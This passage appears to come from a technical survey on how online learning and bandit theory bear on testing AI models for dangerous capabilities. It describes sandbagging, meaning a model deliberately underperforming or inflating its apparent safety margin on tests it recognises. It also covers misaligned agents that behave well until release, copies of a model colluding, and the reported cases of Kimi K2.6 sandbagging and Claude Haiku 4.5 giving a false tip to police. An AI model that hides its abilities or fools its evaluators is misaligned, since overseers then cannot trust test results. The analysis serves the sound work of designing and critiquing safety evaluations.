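At the seed, the model shows a margin of 8. After seven tests, the added width alone pushes the lower bound there below zero, and the tester can no longer certify the condition where exploration began. SafeOpt keeps the overlap of all its intervals, so it could keep a better bound from the first few tests, but further tests would not improve that bound.

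The growth comes from the third step of the derivation, which replaces the length of c with a sum. For n corruptions of size 3, the length is 3√n and the sum is 3n. A tester who stops at the second step gets the added widths in the last column of the table, which stay just under 3.

*A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) also makes repetition useful. Its algorithm measures each chosen point many times and averages the readings before updating the mean. For a single condition tested 100 times, the paper's formula adds about 3 instead of about 30. The algorithm also reduces the effect of corruption on the regret bound, where C no longer multiplies the square root of the number of rounds.

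Neither calculation gets the width much below 3, and no valid calculation could, because a correct interval has to include the true margin, which is 3 below the readings. Repeating the test doesn't change this. The tester must also know how large the corruption is, which again means knowing the size of the gap.

### Why a budget that grows with testing is no help

No algorithm can remove the dependence on C. Bogunovic and colleagues show this with two possible functions whose values lie between −1 and 1. Any option that is good under one function is bad under the other. In each of the first C rounds, the opponent changes the underlying value to zero, a change of at most 1. The learner then gets the same readings under either function and can only guess, so its regret is of the order of C. If C is large enough for the opponent to do this in every round, the learner never finds out which function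 is the true one.

The 2020 paper also has a method for when it is unknown whether the readings are corrupt. It runs two copies of the algorithm, a fast one that treats its readings as correct and a slow one that the learner uses in a randomly chosen 1/C of the rounds. Because the opponent cannot foresee which rounds these are, the slow copy receives only a small amount of corruption, however large C is. If the two copies' intervals contradict each other, the learner can conclude that readings have been corrupted. An extension with more than two copies works even when C is unknown.

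A tester could imitate this by relying on a small, secret selection of the tests. That would help if only some tests were false. With a gap of 3 in every test, C is 3T, and the slow copy would get an average of a third of one round in the whole run. Any tests the tester selected would also be off by 3, so the errors would not make the copies disagree.

Some forms of unlimited corruption are harmless for optimisation. According to Bogunovic and colleagues' 2022 paper, Kirschner and Krause (2021) achieved nearly the usual regret even though the total corruption grew in proportion to T. In their setting, the corruption in each round is bounded and cannot depend on which option the learner chooses. This is plausible because adding the same amount to every option does not change which one is best. But the result does not help a tester find a danger threshold, because a correct ranking of the options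 does not show where the threshold lies.

### Rare false readings of any size

Another weakness of a corruption budget is that a single enormous error can exceed it. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) instead limit the number of rounds in which an opponent can corrupt the reading. The opponent sees where the learner measures before choosing the error, which can be any size, even infinite.

Their algorithms give each reading a weight. Readings within a certain distance of the expected value get full weight. Beyond that distance, the weight falls quickly enough that even an infinite error has a limited effect. The simpler algorithm always uses zero as the expected value. The second adjusts the expected value as it learns, with a first, fixed model as an anchor so that the opponent cannot shift it too far. If no readings are false, both have regret bounds of the same order as GP-UCB's.

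For the simpler algorithm, the average regret per round still tends to zero if the number of false readings grows more slowly than T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving constants aside, that is about 10 false readings in 10,000 rounds. For the adjusting version, the exponent is 1/7, which gives about 4. Ezzerg and colleagues believe these limits are too pessimistic, partly because the proofs must allow for not knowing which readings are false. Without that difficulty, the exponents would be 1/2 and 1/3, or about 100 and 22 false readings in 10,000 rounds. In one of their experiments, the algorithms tuned the training of an image classifier and still performed well when an opponent made about 5 of 140 training runs crash.

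Tests of AI models also fail occasionally because a tool crashes or a scoring program misreads an answer. These methods suit such accidents, although the theorems bound only regret and would need further work to certify a safe set. The theory also assumes the tester knows the number of false readings. In the experiments, the algorithms estimated this number by counting the readings that were too far from the expected value to get full weight.

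That count would miss most of the false readings from a model that holds back. The simpler algorithm gives full weight to any value the function could plausibly take, so that it doesn't discard genuine readings. A margin of 2 at condition 7 is plausible, so that reading gets full weight even though the true margin is −1. The theorem's guarantee covers such readings only under the assumption that there are few of them.

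A model that misleads in every test it recognises soon breaks this assumption. If it recognised two tests in three, as in an earlier example, about 6,700 of 10,000 readings would be false, but the allowance is only about 10. Even if it recognised one test in a hundred, 100 readings would be false. Longer runs widen the gap, because false readings grow in proportion to T while the allowance grows only as T^(1/4). With one false reading in a hundred, and again ignoring constants, false readings exceed the allowance after about 460 rounds.

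## Guarantees against a worst-case opponent

Guarantees for drifting or falsified targets require the tester to supply a numerical limit on how far the target can move or mislead. A tester without such a limit can still ask what an algorithm guarantees against any target, including one that always does whatever hurts the tester most. A result from online learning, the study of repeated decisions with feedback after each one, sounds very reassuring on this question.

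### Ordinary regret and what it compares

In the adversarial version of the bandit problem, an adversary gives each of k actions a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, and the player sees only the loss of the action it chooses. Ordinary regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in the same rounds. The EXP3 algorithm, which chooses actions at random and adjusts the probabilities as it goes, has an expected regret of at most √(7·T·k·ln k) over T rounds, whatever the adversary does. With ten actions, this limit is about 0.13 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.013 per round over a million.

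A tester might conclude that EXP3 will eventually do almost as well as the best fixed choice against any opponent. But Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that the comparison loses its meaning when the opponent reacts. The loss in round t can then depend on all the actions so far, so they write it as f_t(X₁, …, X_t). Ordinary regret compares this with

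f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y),

which is the loss if the adversary had reacted to the player's real history and the player had secretly switched to y at the last moment. No one could play like that in every round. A player who had chosen y from the start would have created a different history, and the adversary might have reacted differently.

An algorithm can therefore have low regret just because its actions make the alternatives look bad. Suppose one action always makes the adversary set every loss to 1 in the next round. A player who keeps repeating that action loses 1 in almost every round, yet the regret stays constant, because any other action would also have lost 1 in those rounds. Something similar could happen to a tester whose first tests lead a model to suspect that it is being tested. Every later test then goes badly whichever one the tester picks, so the regret is low even though a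 different series of tests might have gone well.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed comparing the player with someone who had really played y all along. Policy regret is the player's expected total loss minus

min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

Policy regret is the same as ordinary regret if the adversary ignores the learner's past actions. If the adversary reacts to those actions and can remember the whole game, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

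1. Take any algorithm, and let y be an action that it chooses in round 1 with probability p, where p is above zero. With ten actions, at least one has a p of 0.1 or more.
2. The adversary sets all losses in round 1 to zero.
3. From round 2 onwards, every action loses 1 if the player's first action was y, and 0 if it was not.

The player's expected loss is p(T − 1), while a player who had always chosen some other action would have lost nothing. Policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. Ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round. A better strategy would not help, because the player makes the only choice that matters before receiving any information.

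An adversary can also defeat EXP3 more subtly, by copying its calculations and setting each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. The probabilities then even out, and EXP3 loses about 1/k in every round. If the player had stuck to any one action, its total loss would have grown more slowly than T.

### What a limited memory restores

The proof fails if the adversary has limited memory. Arora and colleagues call an adversary m-memory-bounded if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The player can then divide the run into batches of τ rounds, repeat one action throughout each batch, and give an ordinary algorithm such as EXP3 only the batch's average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the repeated action, so the losses are the same as if the player had always chosen it.

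The length of the batches involves a trade-off. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the costs are as follows.

- EXP3 has a regret of about √(T/τ) over T/τ batches. Each batch lasts τ rounds, so the cost is √(τT).
- The first m rounds of each batch can still reflect earlier actions, which costs up to m·T/τ.
- If τ is T^(1/3), both costs are of order T^(2/3).

The average policy regret per round then falls as T^(−1/3). The player doesn't need to know m exactly, as long as τ is larger. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) proves that no algorithm can improve on a total policy regret of T^(2/3) by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, even if the adversary remembers only one earlier action and the player sees the losses of all actions.

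Tests of AI agents usually take many steps, and in that setting limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to make learning efficient. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) studied games in which the situation changes with every move. They found that learning can still take an exponential number of rounds unless the opponent also uses the same response rule throughout and responds similarly to similar strategies. When all three conditions hold, their algorithms have a policy regret of order √T. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) extends this rate to players who see only part of the situation, and to opponents whose memory fades gradually instead of ending after m rounds.

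The requirement that an opponent respond similarly to similar strategies resembles the Lipschitz condition in SafeOpt, and a model that recognises tests could easily break it. For example, two tests may differ only in whether the model has a tool for submitting its final answer. If the model holds back in only one of them, a tiny change in the tester's strategy produces a large change in the model's response.

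### Models with and without memory between tests

A tester can reset a language model before every test by running each test in a new session with the same weights and no saved files. The model then has no memory of earlier tests, so m is zero. Because the weights don't change, the model's average response to a given test is also fixed, and the punishment for a first action is impossible.

If the tester runs several tests in one session, the model can remember all of them until the session ends. In a session of ten tests, m is at most nine. The batching argument applies, but its batches would have to be longer than ten rounds to be useful, and it is simpler to reset after each test.

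Memory can also outlast a session. Agents may keep notes in files and read them later. A developer may train the model on records of earlier tests, or publish results that end up in its successor's training data. The effect of the first test may then never disappear, so the tester is closer to the case of unbounded memory. Later training data may gradually outweigh older data, so fading memory might be a reasonable model for it, but a tester would need evidence of this before relying on Arora's theorem.

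A model without memory can still give false answers. All these theorems assume that the player sees its true loss. The adversary can make the player's situation worse, but it can't make a bad result look good. A model without memory that adds 3 to its margin in every test satisfies the memory condition, yet a tester with low policy regret would still be wrong about the margin by 3.

### A safety limit set by an opponent

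Regret concerns losses, which a player can make up for later. For safety, the player also has to keep some quantity within a limit. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) showed in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that a player cannot do this and still earn as much as the best fixed strategy. A game with two actions on each side is enough to show it. The player's actions can be called bold and cautious, and the opponent can make a round calm or dangerous.

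| Player's action | Calm round | Dangerous round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

The long-run average penalty must not exceed zero. The benchmark is the best fixed mixture of bold and cautious play that would have met this limit, chosen by someone who knows how many rounds were dangerous. If at most half the rounds were dangerous, that person can play boldly throughout and earn 1 per round, because the calm rounds offset the penalties from the dangerous ones.

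The opponent makes every round dangerous until the player has been bold in at most three-quarters of all rounds so far. Then the opponent plays an equal number of calm rounds and starts again. The player can respond in two ways.

- If the player's share of bold rounds never falls to three-quarters, the danger never ends. The average penalty is then at least about 0.5, well over the limit.
- If the share does fall, half of all rounds have been dangerous by the end of each cycle, so the benchmark has earned 1 per round. The player has been bold in at most 7/8 of the rounds and has earned at most 7/8 per round on average.

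The player either breaks the limit by a fixed amount or keeps falling short of the benchmark by at least an eighth. During dangerous rounds, the player can't know whether enough calm rounds will follow to make up for taking risks.

### Weaker goals that are achievable

Later researchers avoided this result by settling for a weaker guarantee. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, keep the demanding benchmark but guarantee only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of its reward, where ρ is the margin by which some strategy stays within the limits. If that margin is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the player is guaranteed only about 9 per cent of that reward. In return, the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives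 a similar guarantee for problems in which the player's actions change the situation.

Against an adversary, both let safe rounds cancel out unsafe ones, so a player who is far over the limit one day and far below it the next can have no total violation. That is acceptable for a budget, but not for a test that may cause an accident. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) therefore distinguishes this total from hard violation, which adds up only the amounts over the limit.

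A more common approach weakens the benchmark by comparing the player only with fixed actions that satisfy the limit in every round. In the game above, with half of the rounds dangerous, this lowers the benchmark's reward from 1 to 0.25 per round. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) uses this benchmark. Its algorithm has a regret of order √t and a hard violation of roughly the same order after any number of rounds t, even if the adversary sees the player's action before setting the limit.

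However, their player learns the whole constraint function after each round. For a tester, that would mean running one test at condition 5 and learning the margin at every condition. The functions must also be convex and have a limited slope.

Zero violation is possible if the constraints change slowly. According to Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, the method in *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) requires that the player learn the constraints exactly and that some action satisfy them with room to spare. A tester using TVSafeOpt is in a similar position, and also has to limit the change from one step to the next.

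### Noisy constraint values

In September 2026, Aggarwal showed how much these guarantees depend on exact measurements. In his setting, each reading of the constraint is correct on average but noisy. If the noise distribution is unknown, no algorithm can keep both regret and hard violation growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

The proof uses two situations that produce identical readings. In both, the player chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and gains more from a higher x.

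- In situation A, every x up to 0.5 is safe. Each reading is too high or too low by a fixed amount θ, at random.
- In situation B, the readings are exact. The limit itself moves at random between 0.5 − θ and 0.5 + θ.

Staying at 0.5 − θ is safe in both A and B, but it needlessly gives up θ in every round of A. Going up to 0.5 is optimal in A but breaks the limit in half of the rounds in B. Since the player can't tell A from B by the readings, either the regret in A or the expected hard violation in B must be at least θT/3, which is 100 when θ is 0.3 and there are 1,000 rounds.

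AI testers face this ambiguity when a model's scores vary from one run to the next, because the scoring may be unreliable or the model may really be more dangerous in some runs than in others. Knowing the noise distribution helps little. Aggarwal proved that even when the noise follows a known bell curve, regret and hard violation can't both stay below the order of T^0.99, or of T raised to any other power less than 1.

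It is still possible to limit overspending. Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, has a regret of order √T and what he calls a budget violation of order √(T·log T). Budget violation is the largest total overspend in any unbroken stretch of rounds. If a player is alternately 1 under and 1 over the limit for 1,000 rounds, the budget violation is 1 and the hard violation is 500. The measure suits a battery that recharges between uses, but Aggarwal says it does not suit cases where every unsafe action is unacceptable.

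LEDGER also has the weakness of ordinary regret. Aggarwal compares the player with a fixed action on the functions that the adversary actually produced, and states that he does not consider what the adversary would have done if the player had chosen that action. His theorem also requires noise that averages zero given everything that happened before, so it does not cover a model that shows a value 3 too high in every test.

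### Harm that nobody can undo

A total violation of order √T keeps growing even though the average per round tends to zero. Ignoring constants, the total is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. If each unit is one accident with a 1 per cent chance of irreparable harm, the chance of such harm is 63 per cent over the shorter run and more than 99.99 per cent over the longer one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that the usual goal of sublinear regret implicitly assumes that no mistake is irreparable. They want the total added risk of catastrophe over a run to approach zero as the run gets longer. A learner can't achieve this by trial and error, since any untried action might be catastrophic, so they add a mentor whom the learner can ask what to do.

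They found that even with a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe, any algorithm must in general either constantly ask for help or be almost certain to cause one in the worst case. If the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class that standard methods can learn, and advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, their algorithm can bring both the added risk and the share of rounds in which it asks for help towards zero. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic idea as asking whenever the current situation is far from those the learner has already asked about.

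An experienced human could be the mentor when an AI agent does routine work. But it is hard to see who could be the mentor when the goal is to find out how much access a new model can safely have, because the mentor would already have to know roughly what the tests are meant to discover.

### Controlling the rate of violations

Testers can also avoid assumptions about the function by accepting some violations and controlling how many there are. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents an algorithm for this, SAFE-BOCP, which works like SafeOpt but needs neither a norm bound nor a correct kernel. The tester chooses a tolerated violation rate α, such as 5 per cent, and the algorithm keeps the share of unsafe tests at or below it.

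SafeOpt fixes its multiplier β from assumptions about the function. SAFE-BOCP instead adjusts β after every test, using a counter D.

1. If the reading is below zero, the error e is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
2. The algorithm adds η(e − a) to D. The update rate η sets the size of the steps, and a is an internal target slightly below α.
3. If D is zero or less, β is zero. If D is 1 or more, β is infinite. In between, β is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that contains a fraction D of a bell curve.
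4. The algorithm certifies the points where the new lower bound, μ(x) − β·σ(x), is at least zero. The safe seed always stays in the set.

An infinite β rules out everything except the seed, where violations are impossible. Suppose the tester plans 100 tests with α at 5 per cent, η at 2 and D starting at zero. Zhang and colleagues' formula then sets a at about 0.035. Each unsafe reading raises D by 1.93, and each safe one lowers it by 0.07.

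| Point in the run | D | β |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After an unsafe first reading | 1.93 | Infinite (seed only) |
| 14 safe readings later | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 20 safe readings later | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| 28 safe readings later | −0.05 | 0 |

The guarantee holds because the counter D is bounded. An unsafe reading is possible only while D is below 1, so D can never rise above 1 + η(1 − a). D is a running tally of unsafe readings minus an allowance for each test, so limiting D also limits the number of unsafe readings. In this example, the formula for a makes that limit exactly 5.

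This argument doesn't use the kernel or assume that the function stays the same. With exact readings, it would also cover a target that drifts or reacts to earlier tests, provided that the seed stays safe. SafeOpt's theorem covers a narrower range of targets.

In simulations with a badly chosen kernel, Zhang and colleagues found that SafeOpt tested unsafe points, which it is meant to avoid entirely, while SAFE-BOCP kept violations to the chosen rate. They also used SAFE-BOCP to recommend films, counting any film the user rated below 4 out of 5 as a violation.

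### A low rate is not zero

A violation rate of 5 per cent permits five violations in 100 tests of an AI model, and 50 in 1,000. A viewer can tolerate that rate of disappointing films, but the guarantee is of little use if a single violation could release a dangerous program onto the internet. SAFE-BOCP also counts only whether a margin is negative, so margins of −0.1 and −3 have the same effect on D.

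The algorithm becomes cautious only after it has recorded violations. As long as every reading is safe, D keeps falling and β stays at zero, so the algorithm certifies any point where its best estimate of the margin is zero or more, with no allowance for uncertainty. A long safe record also delays its reaction to a violation. After 40 safe readings in the example, D is −2.83, and one unsafe reading raises it only to −0.90, so β would stay at zero until the algorithm recorded a second unsafe reading.

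This problem is more serious when the model holds back. If the model shows a margin of 9 − x when the true margin is 6 − x, the algorithm records tests at conditions 7 and 8 as safe and lowers D, although both conditions are dangerous in real use. The algorithm can spend almost the whole run between 6 and 9 and still record a violation rate of zero. Like SafeOpt's theorem, the guarantee covers only the margin the model shows.

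Running SAFE-BOCP in real use would avoid the false readings only if someone noticed each violation promptly. Anthropic took more than two months to discover Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police, and the algorithm would have counted the tip as safe until then.

Zhang and colleagues have a version for noisy readings, which counts a test as unsafe if the reading falls below a positive threshold instead of zero. The noise must be independent from test to test, and the tester must know how likely large errors are. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 tests and a 90 per cent guarantee, the threshold is about 1.5. That is too low for a model that adds 3, since the reading of 2 at condition 7 would still count as safe. A threshold of 3 would be enough if the readings were otherwise exact, but the tester would have to know the gap to choose it.

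## Models of a target that holds back for its own ends

Unlike an adversarial target, a strategic target hurts the tester only when its own aims require it. A tester who knows those aims can therefore predict when the target will hold back, and one who controls something the target wants can sometimes make honesty the better choice for the target.

A strategic target can pass tests that a careless one would fail. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, and releases it only if it never writes insecure code in a test. A misaligned assistant that wrote insecure code at random in 1 per cent of tasks would pass all the tests only about once in 23,000 attempts,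 so a clean record would be very reassuring. But a misaligned assistant that recognises tests can wait until after its release to write insecure code. It then passes as reliably as a harmless one, and the company's estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

A system is strategic in this sense if it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, even if it has no desires or understanding. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode.

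### Arms that keep part of their reward

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, study a bandit problem in which every arm is an agent with its own interests. One example is a client who repeatedly hires one of several contractors. The chosen contractor produces some value that only it can see, passes part of it to the client and keeps the rest. Passing on more may bring more work, but leaves the contractor less from each job.

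Suppose a client uses EXP3, the low-regret algorithm described earlier, to choose between two contractors, one producing a value of 1 per job and the other 0.8. If the contractors compete, the better one only has to pass on slightly more than 0.8 to the client to get nearly all the work. If neither passes on anything, the client has no reason to prefer either and will probably hire them equally often.

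| Average per round | Better contractor keeps | Other contractor keeps | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | Almost 0.2 | 0 | Slightly over 0.8 |
| Neither passes on anything | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both contractors do better by giving the client nothing. The client's regret is still low, because always hiring the same contractor would also have earned nothing in those rounds.

Braverman and colleagues proved that every low-regret algorithm has this weakness. The proof is simplest when both arms produce a value of 1 and each sees what the other passes on. Each arm passes on nothing until the other passes on something, and everything from then on. An arm that tries to win extra work soon faces a rival offering 1, and a low-regret client will move to the rival unless the first arm offers nearly as much. Over the whole run, an arm can gain at most δ + 1 by breaking the arrangement,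 where δ is the limit on the client's regret. In a long run this gain is negligible per round, so neither arm has much reason to break the arrangement, and the client receives nothing.

Arms can also collude when they see only which arm the client hires. An arm that has fallen behind passes on a tiny amount to attract the client, while the one ahead passes on nothing. If one arm gets too far ahead, the other punishes it by passing on everything. With two arms, the client then receives at most about √(T·δ) over T rounds. Since δ is roughly √T for a good algorithm, the average per round falls as T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the average is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

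These theorems show that such an arrangement can be stable, but they don't show that arms will always reach it. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a low-regret client could also end up in a better equilibrium with the same arms.

### Recovering the second-best value

Measuring policy regret instead would not solve the problem, since no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent that reacts. Braverman and colleagues use the arms' self-interest. Their mechanism resembles a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

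1. The client hires each arm once and treats the amount it passes on as a report of its average value.
2. The client tells the arm with the highest report what the second-highest report was. It then hires that arm for most of the remaining rounds, as long as the arm passes on exactly this amount every time. If the arm ever passes on a different amount, the client stops hiring it for this stage.
3. At the end, the arms get extra rounds in which they can keep everything. An arm that gave a higher report gets more of them.

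The number of extra rounds makes honesty an arm's best choice, whatever the other arms do. An arm that reports w gets u + ln w extra rounds on average, where u is a constant. If its true average value is μ, reporting w takes w from its earnings in the first step and adds μ·ln w to its earnings in the last. The net effect, μ·ln w − w, is greatest when w equals μ.

In the example, the client receives about 0.8 per round over a long run, and the better contractor keeps 0.2. No mechanism that gives each contractor a strategy that is best whatever the others do can guarantee the client more than the second-best value. The mechanism in the example also fails if the contractors' values change over time, because the client learns about them only at the start.

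### Arms that can hide success but not invent it

The mechanism lets an arm pass on more than it has just earned, as when a contractor covers a bad job with its own money. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) rules this out, so an arm can report at most what it received. The paper compares this to an online shop that can conceal a sale but cannot fabricate one. Tests of an AI model's abilities have the same asymmetry, because a model can hide an ability it has but cannot demonstrate one it lacks.

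Their algorithm tries the arms in turn and drops any whose average report is clearly below the best. An arm that under-reports keeps more from each round but risks being dropped early. When only one arm is left, the client hires it for the remaining rounds. At the end, the client returns to that arm the difference between its average report and the second-best average, and pays each of the others a bonus that rises as its average report approaches the best one.

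Honest reporting is then every arm's best strategy. After payments, the client falls short of the second-best value by at most about √(K·T·ln T) over the run, where K is the number of arms. Under the same restriction, Braverman and colleagues' mechanism falls short by about T^(2/3), which is much more when T is large. The improvement comes from dropping arms early. If the trial period has a fixed length, arms know the client will keep hiring them throughout it whatever they report, so the client must offer a bonus proportional to that length to keep them honest.

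### One model without a rival

Both mechanisms depend on competition. With only one arm, there is no second-best value to recover. Braverman and colleagues also point out that an arm the client always chooses has no incentive to pass anything on. An AI developer could use an older model as the rival, but the guarantee would cover only what the older model can do. Copies of the same model could also compete, but copies that reason alike could probably collude easily.

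*Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies online labour platforms where workers want as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible. Some standard bandit algorithms get top performance from these workers without any bonuses, because better work brings more jobs. In the simplest case, this requires that at least two workers can reach the top standard, that everyone knows this standard, and that workers cannot see whom the platform chooses. If at least one worker is honest and the others behave irrationally, the platform is still guaranteed to earn about as much as the best honest worker would produce.

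An AI developer could similarly reward a model by using it more. In tests for dangerous abilities, however, this incentive gives a model that wants to be chosen a reason to hide its abilities, because safety testers give the most access to the model that shows the least danger. A contractor has the opposite incentive, since clients hire whoever delivers the most.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows when an AI's ability to hold back makes testing pointless. In its example, the developer doesn't know how capable an AI is or how biased it is, meaning how far its preferred actions are from those the developer wants. The developer tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit. The AI can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more.

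- If more capable AIs are less biased, the developer does as well as if it had known each AI's capability and bias from the start. A capable AI has no reason to hide its ability, because the developer is willing to give it more freedom.
- If more capable AIs are more biased, the developer can do no better than permit the same actions to every AI. Any attempt to restrict the capable ones more tightly would lead them to pretend to be weak.

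Tests for dangerous abilities are closer to the second case, because testers respond to greater ability with tighter restrictions.

Bergemann and colleagues also treat rewards as free in some of their mechanisms, because a developer can raise a reward signal without spending money. That would solve the payment problem if the model valued the signal. But they note that the preferences a model acquires in training are often opaque, so the developer may not know what would work as a reward.

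A developer can test a single AI without using rivals, payments or punishments. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses an AI that is either aligned or misaligned and that a developer releases only after it passes some tests. If the AI knows when it is being tested, both types pass and the test is useless. If it can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests, a misaligned AI must behave well with the same probability p on every occasion.

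Suppose a misaligned AI gains 1 if it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 if it behaves well there and gets nothing if the developer doesn't release it. If it behaves well with the same probability p in each test and in real use, and release requires good behaviour in all N tests, its expected gain is p^N·(1 − 2p). With one test, its best choice of p is 0.25, so it passes a quarter of the time. With ten tests, its best choice is about 0.45, and it passes all ten with a probability of only 0.04 per cent. A higher p would make release more likely but misbehaviour after release less likely. Chen and colleagues proved that a developer who commits to a release rule in advance can still screen out misaligned AIs that get noisy clues about whether they are being tested, though this may take many tests. If the AI recognises every test, no number of tests will help.

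### A test that ends if the agent looks too dangerous

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out what a single strategic AI does when it knows exactly how the test works. The agent chooses one of several kinds of response, called arms, for each of T test tasks. Each arm has its own probability distribution of scores, and a higher score means a more dangerous response. The agent wants the highest total score it can get. It may have harmful aims, or may just have learned in training to help its user even when this endangers others.

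The danger level h is the running total of the scores. If it reaches a threshold h\* during the test, the tester shuts the agent down or retrains it, and the agent loses all its points. If the total stays below h\*, the tester releases the agent, which then has a free period of T′ rounds without supervision. It spends this period on its favourite arm, which has the highest average score, μ₁. The value of the agent's position during the test is therefore

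v(h) = ν(h) + P(h)·T′·μ₁.

Here ν(h) is what the agent can expect to gain or lose during the rest of the test, and P(h) is its probability of passing.

Dyer and colleagues' example has 50 test tasks and five arms, with average scores of 78.4, 54.9, 53, 25 and 2.4. Each score is 0, 10, 20, 50, 70 or 90. The favourite arm scores 90 three times out of four, while the weakest scores 0 95 per cent of the time.

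With a threshold of 200, an agent that makes full effort ends the run after about three tasks and is left with nothing. An agent that passes earns an average of 7,840 points over a free period of 100 rounds. If the agent uses only the weakest arm during the test, its total averages 120 and, under the paper's distributions, stays below 200 about 82 per cent of the time. This strategy therefore earns about 6,400 points on average from the free period alone.

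### When holding back is optimal

Dyer and colleagues count any choice of an arm with a lower average than the favourite as sandbagging, if the rules of the test are the reason for it. They proved that, close enough to the threshold, the agent chooses the arm with the best chance of passing whenever

(h + T′·μ₁)·β ≥ ε.

If the agent fails, it loses the sum in brackets, which is the points it has collected plus the value of the free period. The safest arm raises the chance of passing by at least β compared with any other arm. A different arm could add at most ε to the expected points from the rest of the test, counting only runs that the agent passes. Holding back is therefore optimal when the safest arm protects more than the agent could gain from a more dangerous one.

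Suppose the threshold is 200, the free period is 100 rounds and the agent's total is 150 before the last task of a test. Any score of 50 or more on that task would end the run.

| Arm | Chance of passing | Expected points overall |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite (average 78.4) | 10% | About 800 |
| Second weakest (average 25) | 75% | About 6,000 |
| Weakest (average 2.4) | 97% | About 7,750 |

In this position β is 0.22 and ε is about 6. The left side of the condition is 7,990 × 0.22, or about 1,760, so holding back is clearly optimal. Without a free period the left side would be 33, and the agent would still hold back just to keep its 150 points.

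The theorem's assumptions certainly hold when the total is 190, because any score above zero would end the run. For totals further from the threshold, Dyer and colleagues computed the best strategy numerically. With a threshold of 200, the agent soon switches to the weakest arm and mostly stays with it. With a threshold of 1,000, it uses its favourite arm for the first 5 to 10 tasks and then a mixture of weaker ones. A longer free period shortens this initial phase.

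This fits some of the evidence from real models. Kimi K2.6, for example, sandbagged only when a note said a high score would count against it. But an optimal agent is an idealisation, and nobody has shown that a real model weighs its options this way.

### A statistical test for holding back

A tester who sees low scores wants to know whether the agent is holding back or can't do any better. Dyer and colleagues compare how probable the observed scores are under each explanation. For incompetence, they assume an agent that always uses the weakest arm. For sandbagging, they assume the optimal strategy. The test statistic is the likelihood ratio

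Λ = P(scores if incompetent) / P(scores if sandbagging).

If Λ is above a chosen cutoff, the tester concludes that the agent is incompetent. A higher cutoff makes it less likely that a sandbagging agent passes as incompetent, but more likely that the tester accuses an honest one of sandbagging. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of these two explanations has a lower rate of one error for the same rate of the other. The tester needs only the scores, not the agent's internals or the arms it chose.

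For every combination of threshold and free period, Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs under each explanation. The middle column of the table follows from the distributions they list.

| Threshold | How often an honest, incompetent agent passes | How well the likelihood-ratio test works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | Almost useless with a free period of 100 rounds |
| 200 | 82% | Reasonably well with up to 100 free rounds, less well with more |
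| 500 | Over 99% | Nearly perfectly, even with 10²⁰⁰ free rounds |

The paper is inconsistent about the strictest threshold, because it also lists 100 free rounds at that threshold among the cases where the test performs reasonably well. The general pattern is still clear, and the maximum score of 90 helps explain it.

An agent with a very long free period cares almost only about passing. It uses the weakest arm as long as any other arm would increase the risk of failure. But if its total is so low that even scoring 90 on every remaining task would leave it below the threshold, full effort carries no risk. The agent then switches to its favourite arm, which reveals that it had been holding back.

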